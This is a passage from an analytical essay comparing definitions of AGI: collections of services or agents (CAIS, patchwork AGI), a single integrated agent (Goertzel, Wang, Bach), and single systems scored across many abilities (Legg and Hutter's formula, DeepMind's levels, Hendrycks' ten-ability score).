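The retrospective essay *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* is more critical. It still agrees with much of the report but argues that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report had given the impression, perhaps unintentionally, that people would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy. This omission is serious for defining AGI as a collection, because if the translator, the programmer and the planner are all the same model with different instructions, it is harder to explain why they count as many systems rather than one.

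Drexler later answered by treating breadth as one more job. The subtitle of a June 2025 essay on Drexler's site *AI Prospects* includes the phrase "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role." A broad model might identify what a customer wants and then pass most of the work to cheaper or more skilled systems.

### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that cites Drexler as a predecessor, applies a similar idea to the AI agents that companies now deploy. It defines AGI in a fairly ordinary way, as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Its patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself.

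Their main example is a financial report on a company. Agent A is an orchestrator, a program that splits a job and sends the parts to other systems. It has agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. The network can produce an analysis that no member could have produced alone.

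The example assumes that last claim. One agent with a search engine, a document reader and the ability to run code could do the whole job, so the example shows how work moves around a network better than it shows that a network is necessary. Tomašev and colleagues give reasons why skills might stay spread out. Agents have different tools, and the software around a model often makes it better in one field and worse in others. The best available model is also too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough.

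Agents can share work only if they can find one another and interpret one another's messages, so the hypothesis depends on shared protocols. Two examples are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different makers exchange tasks. With a common standard, 100 systems need only 100 adapters, one each, while they might otherwise need a separate connection for every pair, or 4,950 in total (n(n − 1)/2 for n systems).

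If connecting agents remains expensive, Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse and patchwork AGI to arrive later, if at all. If the cost falls close to zero, the network could grow quickly. General ability might build up gradually as agents gain skills, or appear suddenly when someone introduces an orchestrator that makes better use of the skills agents already have. Patchwork AGI might not need a central orchestrator, since agents could borrow or buy skills from one another.

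Patchwork AGI is less deliberate than CAIS. Drexler mostly describes people and AI services developing a new service because a client wants it. A patchwork could form among products from many companies without anyone planning it, and people might not recognise it at once.

### People inside the network

AGI of this kind would be a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. Tomašev and colleagues describe it as a mature, decentralised economy of agents in which people mainly orchestrate and verify. The word "orchestrate" is awkward here, because a collection does not coordinate itself if people hand out all the tasks. Perhaps they mean that people would choose the overall goals and check the results, while agents would route most of the tasks in between. If people also did the routing, the collection would be little more than a set of well-connected tools.

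Tomašev and colleagues also consider a network that includes people as components. Unlimited human help would make the idea trivial, because almost any collection of AI systems could then do everything humans do. They therefore ask how much of the work people do and who is in charge. They would count a network as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if its agents set the objectives, coordinated the work, and hired people only for narrow expert tasks or physical ones.

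This is a sensible place to draw the line, but it mixes the question of how much human help a network needs with the question of who chooses its objectives. A network might need very little help and still take all its objectives from people, while another might set its own objectives and need human experts every hour. The first seems closer to general ability and the second closer to independence, so a definition of AGI based on ability should probably give more weight to the amount of help than to who chose the objectives.

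### Recognising that it has arrived

Testers can give a single system a set of tests and see whether it passes, but a patchwork may have no obvious boundary or launch date. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for a network of agents that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to meet a threshold for general intelligence.

For a network N, this means looking at the set

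E = {t : N solves task t, and no member of N solves t alone}

and asking whether the tasks in E are varied enough. In practice, observers could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They could also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Because general ability might grow continuously, Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching trends as well as thresholds.

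The word "routinely" is useful because it excludes a network that succeeds once by luck. The comparison with individual members is more of a problem, because two programs that each hold half of a phone book can together answer questions that neither could answer alone. The definition therefore relies on its threshold for breadth to exclude such cases, and Tomašev and colleagues do not say where that threshold lies. E can also shrink as AI improves. If one member became able to do every task alone, E would be empty, although the network could do at least as much as before. The proposal therefore covers one route to AGI, in which the combination is general before any member is, and could miss the others.

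It is also unclear what a member can do "alone" if the network consists of copies of one model, which Tomašev and colleagues allow. A thousand copies might finish in an hour a task that would take one copy six weeks. The network can then solve a task that no member can solve if the deadline is an hour, but it may only be faster if there is no deadline.

### How this differs from a plain toolset

A self-coordinating collection, unlike a toolset, must get each task to the right system without a person's help. A set of excellent tools that an office worker operates, copying the output of one into the next, meets the toolset definition but not this one. Like a toolset, Drexler's pool can still consist largely of services that are not agents.

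In another respect the stronger view is more permissive. If no tool can write the financial report but four agents can produce it together, a self-coordinating collection passes that task, while the toolset fails it unless the four agents count as one tool. A pool could therefore, at least in principle, have general ability before there is a separate tool for every task.

A single system that can do everything meets the toolset definition but is not a patchwork AGI, which consists of agents that individually fall short of AGI. Drexler's pool could contain a single system like this as one of its products, but would not need one.

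The views also differ on whether a system must be able to handle tasks that do not exist yet, which a toolset need not do. CAIS requires the pool to be able to develop services for new tasks, so a pool that lacks a service for a new task can still count as general if it can develop one. The patchwork hypothesis does not include this ability in its definition, although a network might acquire it by adding agents that can build other agents.

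The two definitions also differ on physical work. A toolset without a competent cleaning robot falls short of AGI, but a network of agents that ran a hotel and hired people to clean the rooms could still be a patchwork AGI in the weaker sense.

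## AGI as one integrated agent

The integrated-agent definition requires one autonomous agent whose abilities work together. Pennachin and Goertzel described the goal as a program that solves many kinds of complex problems and controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions." A network of programs that divide tasks among themselves would meet that description only if it also behaved as a single agent.

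Pennachin and Goertzel also listed five abilities that an AGI should have if it is to resemble human general intelligence:

- solving general problems across domains, in the same sense that a human can
- most probably, solving problems in particular domains and contexts with particular efficiency
- using its general and specialised abilities together, "in a unified way"
- learning from its environment, from other intelligent systems and from teachers
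- getting better at new types of problems as it gains experience with them

The third ability is the main difference between this definition and the collection views. Someone with a poor social sense but strong logical ability can still work out, slowly and with effort, why a colleague is offended, while a socially gifted person sees it at once. General reasoning can make up for a weak specialised ability because both belong to the same mind, whereas a logic program and a social-advice program on separate computers cannot make up for each other.

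The opening description includes worries and feelings but the list does not, so there are two definitions, one of a mind with an inner life and the other of a versatile learner. Pennachin and Goertzel lean towards the second when they write that intelligence is "about what, not how", meaning that a definition should not specify a system's internal workings. But they allow that any sufficiently intelligent system may need certain internal structures. They thought psychology and AI were far from being able to test this.

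### Do separately built parts add up?

Their case for building a single integrated system has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A mind uses its abilities jointly.
2. The best way to build an ability on its own is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole mind.
3. Therefore, people cannot make a mind by simply joining finished parts.

In an undated essay on the website of IIIM, an AI research institute in Iceland, Goertzel defends the first premise by arguing that the parts of the brain, like the organs of the body, evolved to work closely together. This close cooperation is plausible for most of what people do. Cooking for guests, for example, takes reading, timing, a sense of smell and remembering that one guest can't eat nuts.

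However, Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose the ability to understand or speak words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Abilities can cooperate without depending on one another, so this doesn't refute the premise. But if mathematical ability can survive the loss of language, it is less obvious that an engineer has to build the two together.

The second premise is easiest to see with perception. A program built only to label photographs can correctly answer "cup". A robot that wants to pick up the cup also needs to know where the handle is and whether the cup is full, and the labelling program may have discarded that information because it was scored only on its labels. Pennachin and Goertzel met this problem when they combined ideas from several branches of AI in their own system, Novamente, and had to "reinvent" most of them to make them fit. Kurshan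 (2023), in *From Pursuit of the Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach*, similarly claims that more recent programs for tasks such as face recognition and robotic motion might need complete redesigns before they could serve as parts of an AGI.

Novamente is weak evidence, because its builders had not achieved AGI and another design might have needed less reinvention. Language models are better evidence. They acquire most of their abilities in one training run, and Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that their linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separated.

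Measurements inside the models support the same conclusion. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) discusses synergy, which here means information that two parts carry together and neither carries alone. Suppose a lamp is on only when exactly one of two switches is up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, you need to see both to learn anything about whether the lamp is on. Synergy in neural networks increases as they learn more diverse tasks. Researchers have also tested its role by removing attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. Removing the most synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks disproportionately, compared with removing heads that mostly duplicated one another's information. The researchers measured synergy only between pairs of components, so they could have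 missed synergy among larger groups.

These results support the idea that abilities work better when they develop together, but not that someone has to design the whole mind in advance. Training on a broad task seems to have produced much of the integration that Pennachin and Goertzel thought they would have to engineer.

If the best way to build a part depends on the whole, parts built separately and then joined will usually work less well than parts made for each other, but they may still work. Language models, for example, use search engines and unmodified calculators. A calculator is easy to add because 48 times 76 has the same answer whatever it is used for. Perception, memory and planning are harder to add because what counts as a good result depends on the goals of the rest of the system. The argument therefore holds against a collection of unconnected programs, but not against every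 system assembled from parts.

### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel's own account of what joined parts usually lack is cognitive synergy, in which several mental processes within one system help each other past bottlenecks. In the IIIM essay he suspects that this is the main missing ingredient in AI. (It is a different idea from synergy in information theory, although both concern parts that achieve more together.)

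*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2018) suggests that when working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about, gets stuck on a problem, it passes the problem to long-term memory, which can later pass an answer back. For example, someone might fail to remember an actor's name, give up, and then have the name come to mind while washing the dishes.

Goertzel calls a process stuck when it can't find a step that is likely to bring the system much closer to its goals. If conf is the process's confidence that it knows how to make progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

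stuck = 1 − conf

Two processes A and B have cognitive synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. The process that isn't stuck can then help the other, provided that they can exchange their work cheaply enough. In Goertzel's example, a system has concluded that Bob is nice and could go on to conclude that Bob is helpful. Process A is logical inference. Process B is evolutionary learning, which generates many candidate solutions, keeps the best and varies them. Asking B for help makes sense if

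cost(A to B) + cost(B's step) + cost(B to A) ≪ cost(A's step)

where "A to B" means translating A's work into a form that B can use, and ≪ means "is much less than". With invented numbers, inference alone might cost 100 units, while each translation costs 5 and the evolutionary search costs 20. The detour costs 30 in total, so it saves 70.

Goertzel conjectures that processes with a lot of synergy will be similar enough to translate each other's partial results, but different enough not to fail in the same places. This is sensible, because two copies of one chess engine would fail in the same positions and could do little to help each other, and a chess engine and a translation program couldn't use each other's partial results.

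Goertzel's measure of synergy detects whether two processes have different strengths, but so do the tools in a good toolset. A chess engine and a translator would score well on it, because the translator gets stuck in a chess game that the engine can play, and the engine gets stuck on a foreign newspaper that the translator can read. Goertzel can reply that his processes belong to one system and work on the same memory. In that case, the shared memory and easy translation between processes make the system integrated, and the measure should include them.

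Goertzel applied cognitive synergy to PrimeAGI, a design in which a logic engine, an evolutionary program learner and a pattern miner all work on one large network of knowledge. If one of them can't usefully extend a pattern, it can pass the pattern to another. Goertzel admits that his arguments about PrimeAGI are "hand-wavy", and he writes that nobody had yet systematically studied the proposed synergy between two methods for forming new concepts. In 2018, cognitive synergy was a principle for designing systems and not yet an established finding.

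Language models with tools already do something similar to the exchange Goertzel has in mind. A model can write a program, run it, and use the error message to correct both the program and its own reasoning. Running the program exposes mistakes that the model would otherwise miss. This exchange is cruder than Goertzel's because everything has to pass through text, but it includes partial results as well as finished answers.

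### Hybrid, integrated and unified routes

Wang distinguishes three routes to AGI by what the builders do first.

Researchers who take the hybrid route develop individual functions with different techniques and then connect them. Pennachin and Goertzel warned that these techniques may prove incompatible.

Builders who take the integrated approach design an architecture first and then make modules to fit it. This avoids some of the incompatibility, but they have to decide where each function ends. Recognising a friend's voice, for example, could belong to hearing or to memory. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a plan for a household robot that takes this approach. The central component is an agent written in Soar, an architecture for modelling human thought that began with Allen Newell. The agent keeps track of the situation and connects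 the robot's body to a language model, which it consults for knowledge. It compares the model's answers with its own stored knowledge, and can ask a person to confirm a plan before acting on it. If the model suggested fetching milk from a fridge that the agent had recorded as empty, the agent could reject the suggestion. The developers had so far done little to connect the language model to this particular agent.

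The unified route begins with one core technique, which the builders gradually extend. The main uncertainty is whether a single technique can be extended far enough. Wang takes this route with NARS, a reasoning system based on one kind of logic. This approach follows from Wang's view that intelligence is the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system in those conditions has limited computing power, faces tasks that can arrive at any time with deadlines, and has to make guesses that it may later withdraw.

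Language models don't fit neatly into these categories. They look unified because one training method gives them most of their abilities, but products that add calculators and search engines to them look hybrid. Kurshan classifies GPT-4 as hybrid because it can use the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha. Wang's routes describe how people build a system rather than what they end up with, so this ambiguity has limited bearing on the definition. A team could start with incompatible parts, give them a common memory and common goals, and finish with one integrated agent.

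### MicroPsi: needs, urges and emotion

A system can have all five abilities on Pennachin and Goertzel's list and still depend on people for its goals. Joscha Bach's MicroPsi is an attempt to build agents that find their own goals. It is based on the Psi theory of Dietrich Dörner, a psychologist at the University of Bamberg. The article *PSI* presents the theory as a computational account of human psychology that starts from five basic needs and in which thinking, motivation and emotion interact.

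Bach (2016), in *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture*, argues that human minds are solutions to a very specific class of control problems and that general intelligence is a by-product. An organism has to stay fed, avoid injury and get along with its group, and the thinking it does for these purposes is also useful elsewhere. Bach objects that classical architectures such as Soar tend to treat thinking as an isolated problem-solving ability. The agents in the MicroPsi Project's *From Artificial Intelligence to Artificial Consciousness* are virtual creatures whose motives stem from physiological and cognitive urges.

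Bach extends the list of needs. Some are physical, such as food, water and an intact body. Others are social, including acceptance by a group and conformity to norms the agent has adopted. The cognitive needs are for competence, less uncertainty, and beauty or elegance. Every goal has to serve at least one need, so an agent that explores a cave for no practical reason may be reducing its uncertainty.

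A need is like a tank that empties over time. Let v be how full it is, from 0 to 1, and let w be the need's weight, or how much it matters compared with other needs. In a later version of the model, the strength of the resulting urge is

u = w(1 − v)²

With a weight of 1, a water tank that is 80% full produces an urge of 0.04, while one that is 30% full produces an urge of 0.49. Because the shortage is squared, small shortages barely influence the agent, while large ones influence it strongly.

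Suppose the agent drinks from a river. The tank fills, which produces a pleasure signal, and the agent learns to associate the urge for water with the river. The signal also strengthens the memory of the steps that led there, so those steps can serve as a plan next time. A motive is an urge together with a situation that would satisfy it. To choose between motives, the agent considers how strong each urge is, whether there is an opportunity to satisfy it, and how likely the agent is to succeed. A competing motive also has to overcome a selection threshold before it can replace the current one. Without this threshold, an agent that was both hungry and thirsty might keep turning back halfway between the river and the fruit trees.

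Emotion works through settings that change how the agent thinks. These include the selection threshold, the resolution level (how much detail the agent considers) and the securing rate (how often it checks its surroundings). If the river is about to dry up, the need for water becomes urgent, so the agent plans in less detail, checks its surroundings less often and resists distractions. If it keeps failing, its sense of competence falls, so it checks its surroundings more often and switches goals more easily. Bach regards an emotional state as a configuration of such settings, together with pleasure or distress, not as a separate module. Emotions such as anger at a rival also involve an object, which the agent associates with one of its needs.

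Emotion is useful here because an agent with limited time can't examine every option, and the settings control how widely and deeply it searches. This is also a clear example of integration, because a change in one need can affect perception, memory, planning and action at once.

MicroPsi does not show that general intelligence requires any of this. The only planning on Bach's list of the agents' abilities is "simple planning", and the agents live in simulated worlds, including one in Minecraft. Even if human intelligence arose as a by-product of keeping a body alive, a machine might acquire similar abilities in another way. Programmers could also adjust how deeply a program searches without thinking of the adjustment as an emotion. Bach distinguishes having an emotion from behaving as if one had it, and asks whether having one might be a way of processing information. A version of MicroPsi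 for conversational agents has no self-model through which the agents could notice their own feelings, so it falls some way short of the worries in the 2007 description.

### Goertzel, Wang and Bach in 2025 and 2026

Goertzel still expects AGI to come from many components in one architecture. In the subtitle of his August 2025 conference paper, *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, 2025), he calls his current software framework "a practical path" to beneficial AGI. In a 2026 post, *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he accepts that language models may be a valuable component but denies that they are the main architecture. The things he thinks an AGI needs include memory that lasts across episodes, reasoning that can inspect its own intermediate steps, a way to divide attention among goals, and a model of itself, but he does not list feelings. He also wants developers to train language models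 as agents from the start instead of adding agency later.

A reader replied that the programming agent Claude Code already inspects intermediate steps in practice, by writing, running and adjusting programs. The reader added that people work similarly on paper. This is a fair objection if only the result matters. Goertzel also argues that extra computing power is producing smaller and smaller gains. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, although the score doesn't show how much of the progress came from scale.

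Goertzel writes that an architecture like his produces large gains only when all the parts work together. If so, poor results from an unfinished version are weak evidence of how the finished one would perform, and the approach is hard to refute or support before it succeeds. He believes human-level AGI could arrive within 12 to 18 months of his post, though it could easily take 36 to 48. In the 2026 interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira gives Goertzel's date as 2029.

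In September 2026, Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Doing what an experienced AI researcher can do, but faster, is a very high standard for general intelligence, so his objection depends on Astra's lack of creativity, which is harder to measure.

Bach also told Musser that current systems fall short, but for a different reason. He said a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet or use vast computing power for simple queries. It would be more compact than a human, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. His criterion is efficient learning rather than emotion or integration, so a perfectly unified agent that had read the whole internet would still not meet it.

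In his introduction, last updated in February 2026, Wang rejects treating AGI and large language models as the same thing. He considers claims that AGI has arrived to be personal opinions, because researchers don't agree on how to measure it. He also warns that people who say a system has an ability often mean that it once demonstrated an instance of it. Wang thinks an AGI should combine many cognitive functions, such as learning, reasoning, perceiving and acting, but his theory of intelligence does not require human emotions.

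### What counts as one agent

The integrated-agent definition excludes a toolset, even one that outperforms the average person at every useful task. It also excludes Drexler's pool of services and a patchwork of agents, unless the whole network develops common goals and uses its abilities as one agent. The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, applied a similar principle to Astra, noting that a single AI system does not necessarily have all the abilities shown across several.

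An integrated agent can have separate parts. The Soar robot could qualify if it became capable enough, even though its language model comes from elsewhere, because one agent would decide what to ask the model and what to do with the answer. The agent also doesn't have to behave like a human. Pennachin and Goertzel thought it unreasonable to expect a program without a human body to talk convincingly about having the flu.

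If intelligence is defined by what a system does, testers should be able to detect integration from its behavior. They could set tasks that require several abilities at once and change the goal halfway through. For example, a driving assistant combines language, social understanding and driving if it slows down and looks for somewhere to stop when a passenger mentions feeling sick. A collection of systems that did this reliably and learned from each trip to do better on the next would be hard to distinguish from an integrated agent. Anyone who still refused to call it AGI would need a reason other than the five abilities.

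That reason might be that it has no aims of its own. A language model that answers a question and then stops has no project to return to the next day. A harness can give it a goal and keep it working for hours, but the goal usually comes from a user and ends with the job. On the modest reading of the 2007 text, an AGI doesn't need lasting aims, because none of the five abilities requires them. A model that never learned from its work would still fail, since the last two abilities require learning and improvement with experience. On the demanding reading, an AGI has predispositions and worries of its own, so a system that could do any job but had no aims of its own would not qualify as an AGI.

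## AGI as one system scored across many abilities

Some definitions of AGI require a single system to have the whole range of abilities but set no conditions on its parts, motives or feelings. A tester gives the system many different tasks and judges only the results. A set of unconnected tools does not meet such a definition, but a system that could do any job could meet it even if it had no aims of its own.

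### Legg and Hutter's formula

The most general version comes from Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they write that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a puzzle. Their formula is

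Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which is formally a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
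- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

The environments can't all count equally because there are infinitely many of them. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 next.

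Suppose that there are only three environments. In one, the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. In another, it has to climb a slide, which earns nothing, before it can enjoy the ride down. The last is chess. Let their complexities be 2, 3 and 5 bits (real ones would be far larger), so that their weights are 0.25, 0.125 and about 0.031. With invented rewards, three agents score as follows:

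| Agent | Alternating | Slide | Chess | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Simple learner | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.275 |
| Three specialists and a dispatcher | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.366 |

The simple learner's score, for example, is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.275. This is well above the chess program's score, even though the learner cannot play chess. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program because Deep Blue fails to exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

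### A dispatcher with specialists is also an agent

The agent in the table's last row consists of three programs, each perfect at one game, and a dispatcher that works out which game it is in. It loses a little reward while finding out. If h is everything that has happened so far and d(h) is the specialist that the dispatcher chooses, the combination acts according to

π(a | h) = π_d(h)(a | h)

which means that the probability of action a is whatever the chosen specialist would give it. This is a rule for choosing the next action, so the formula treats it as one agent and gives it a score like any other.

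Legg and Hutter intended this. Their definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent", and they write that they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. Without the dispatcher, the three specialists produce three candidate next actions and no way to choose between them, so the formula has nothing to score. The formula therefore distinguishes a connected collection from a plain toolset, but not from an integrated mind.

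The formula also doesn't separate machines from people. Legg and Hutter mention that the agent π could be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard, so an office worker who operates a set of narrow tools would also get a score. Using the formula to define *artificial* general intelligence requires adding a condition that no part of the agent is a person.

Elsewhere in the paper, Legg and Hutter object to using human IQ tests on computers because a computer that passed might be "nothing more than a collection of specific algorithms" for common test questions, and next to useless at anything else. Their objection is to how little such a collection could do. A collection that also did well in the enormous range of other environments would score highly under their formula.

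Researchers in this tradition still usually want one algorithm. In *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis that Hutter supervised, Majeed (2021) asks for a single algorithm that can adapt to different situations instead of a different one for every task. The formula doesn't require this choice about how to build AGI.

The formula has serious limits as a test because no program can calculate K for every environment, and the ranking of two agents can change with the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to make it practical in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. If this objection is right,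 the weights need another justification.

The formula's biggest gap as a definition of AGI is that it has no human standard. It ranks agents but sets no score at which one becomes generally intelligent. Legg and Hutter even suspect that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

### Google DeepMind's levels

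Legg later co-wrote *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), which defines AGI using an explicit human standard. It rates systems by performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and by generality, meaning how many tasks they can do that well. A general system has to reach a given performance level on most cognitive tasks, while a narrow system has to reach it only on its own tasks.

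| Level | Standard | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

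In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1, "Emerging AGI". The models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but most of their other abilities were weaker. A 2025 revision renamed the "Virtuoso" level "Exceptional".

"Levels of AGI" treats "Competent AGI" as the best match for many earlier definitions. This level is more demanding than it sounds, because the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for instance, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A Competent AGI would therefore be much more versatile than any human, as would a set of tools that matched the average practitioner of every job.

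Like the 2007 formula, the levels concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so Morris and colleagues don't require consciousness or feelings. They also don't require physical abilities, although they accept that these would make a system more general. They do require some abilities for managing one's own thinking, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an independent agent, because people might build an AGI and choose to use it only as a tool.

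The definition is still incomplete because Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks or say what proportion a system must pass. They expect the proportion to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are not consistently good at everything either. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that no institution has a procedure for making such revisions, and that the choice of tests remains tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. That tie matters because the laboratory, Google DeepMind, also builds systems it might one day want to call AGI.

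Another weakness is that generality has only two values, narrow and general, while performance has several. A system that reaches the Competent standard on a third of cognitive tasks fits neither category well. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead grades generality in levels.

### From levels to profiles

Google DeepMind has since begun to supply the missing tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg also co-wrote, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require the basic faculties to work together.

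Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to a system and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They would report how the system ranks against those people on each faculty, without combining the results into one number. A system that scores below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work.

This standard is lower than the performance of the median skilled adult, but it is still harder to meet than it looks. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be larger, but still well under half. A system just above the median on every faculty would have more even abilities than most people.

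The paper illustrates the method with imaginary systems because good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition were largely missing. In March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to create such tests.

### Ten abilities and a single score

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures these abilities with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model and combines the results into one number. Psychologists developed the model by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. The model has three layers, with Spearman's general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in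 the middle, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how Hendrycks and colleagues adapted a model of human abilities to machines. A standard version of that model has 16 broad abilities. They dropped six physical or sensory ones and derived ten machine abilities from the rest. Each is worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

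| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

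Many of the questions are easy for people, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, which of two notes is higher, or what the main conflict was in a film from last weekend. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories.

The project's website, also titled *A Definition of AGI*, gives scores for these two models only. The 57% score is for a 2025 model and does not apply to later ones such as GPT-6 Astra. Anyone can grade a newer model, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of supplying one fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for companies to train on the answers, but two graders may give the same model different scores.

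A perfect score requires more than the definition's wording suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested abilities, not just someone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would score lower.

### Whether tools count

GPT-5's zero for memory storage raises the question of whether a system gets credit for an ability it borrows from a tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such borrowing a "capability contortion" and give two examples. Developers make up for missing long-term memory by putting everything relevant, such as all of a project's code, into the text the model reads each time. They also connect models to search tools because models often recall facts wrongly.

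In their view, both workarounds only make a model look general, and that appearance breaks down easily. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation and fails when a job needs weeks of accumulated context. A search tool retrieves facts from a database but does not give the model a lasting memory of its own experience. They suggest that this memory could come from a module added to the original model, as long as the module keeps adjusting the model in response to experience.

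Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their products work, the parts may not be separable, and a test of the bare model would not show how the product performs in use. They add that human brains also have modules with different functions. But they acknowledge that this approach makes a model seem to become more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A test of historical knowledge also stops measuring memory if the system can look up the answers. At a minimum, they want the people in the comparison group to have the same tools.

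Morris and colleagues left the question open and thought the answer might depend on the task. For example, it makes sense to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative.

The disagreement is partly about what the test is for. Taking away a system's tools helps explain why it fails, because it shows which ability is weak. But if AGI is a matter of what a system can do, a test for AGI should leave the tools in. On that view, the strongest part of Hendrycks and colleagues' case is their prediction that workarounds will fail on long jobs. Testers could check this by having an assistant that keeps notes in a file run an office for a month, then asking it which suppliers had been late and why the office had stopped using one of them. If it answered as well as a good employee and used what it had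 learned, a zero for memory would be hard to justify.

Counting tools as part of the system brings the single-system definition closer to the collection views, since a model with enough tools is much like a dispatcher with specialists. The two differ only if testers fix the system's configuration before they choose the tasks. If testers can add a chess engine for the chess test and a legal database for the law test, they are choosing a new system for each task, which the toolset definition allows.

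### Human categories and machine abilities

The ten abilities come from patterns in human test scores, and a machine's abilities might divide up differently. A person who can repeat a long list of numbers backwards probably has a good working memory, which also helps with reasoning, but a program could reverse the list with one line of code and be unable to reason.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that psychologists check that a test measures what it should by trying it on a sample of people like those who will take it. Showing that a test works for humans therefore doesn't show that it works for language models. Morris and colleagues make a similar point and want researchers to check human tests before using them on machines.

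Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that their definition is about matching humans, so human abilities are the right ones to compare. This is a good defense of their choice of abilities. If a system can't remember what happened yesterday, it lacks something that people have, whatever the natural divisions of machine intelligence turn out to be. But the reply doesn't show that passing a short test means the same thing for a machine as for a person. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this problem by asking testers to reword questions and by treating success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient.

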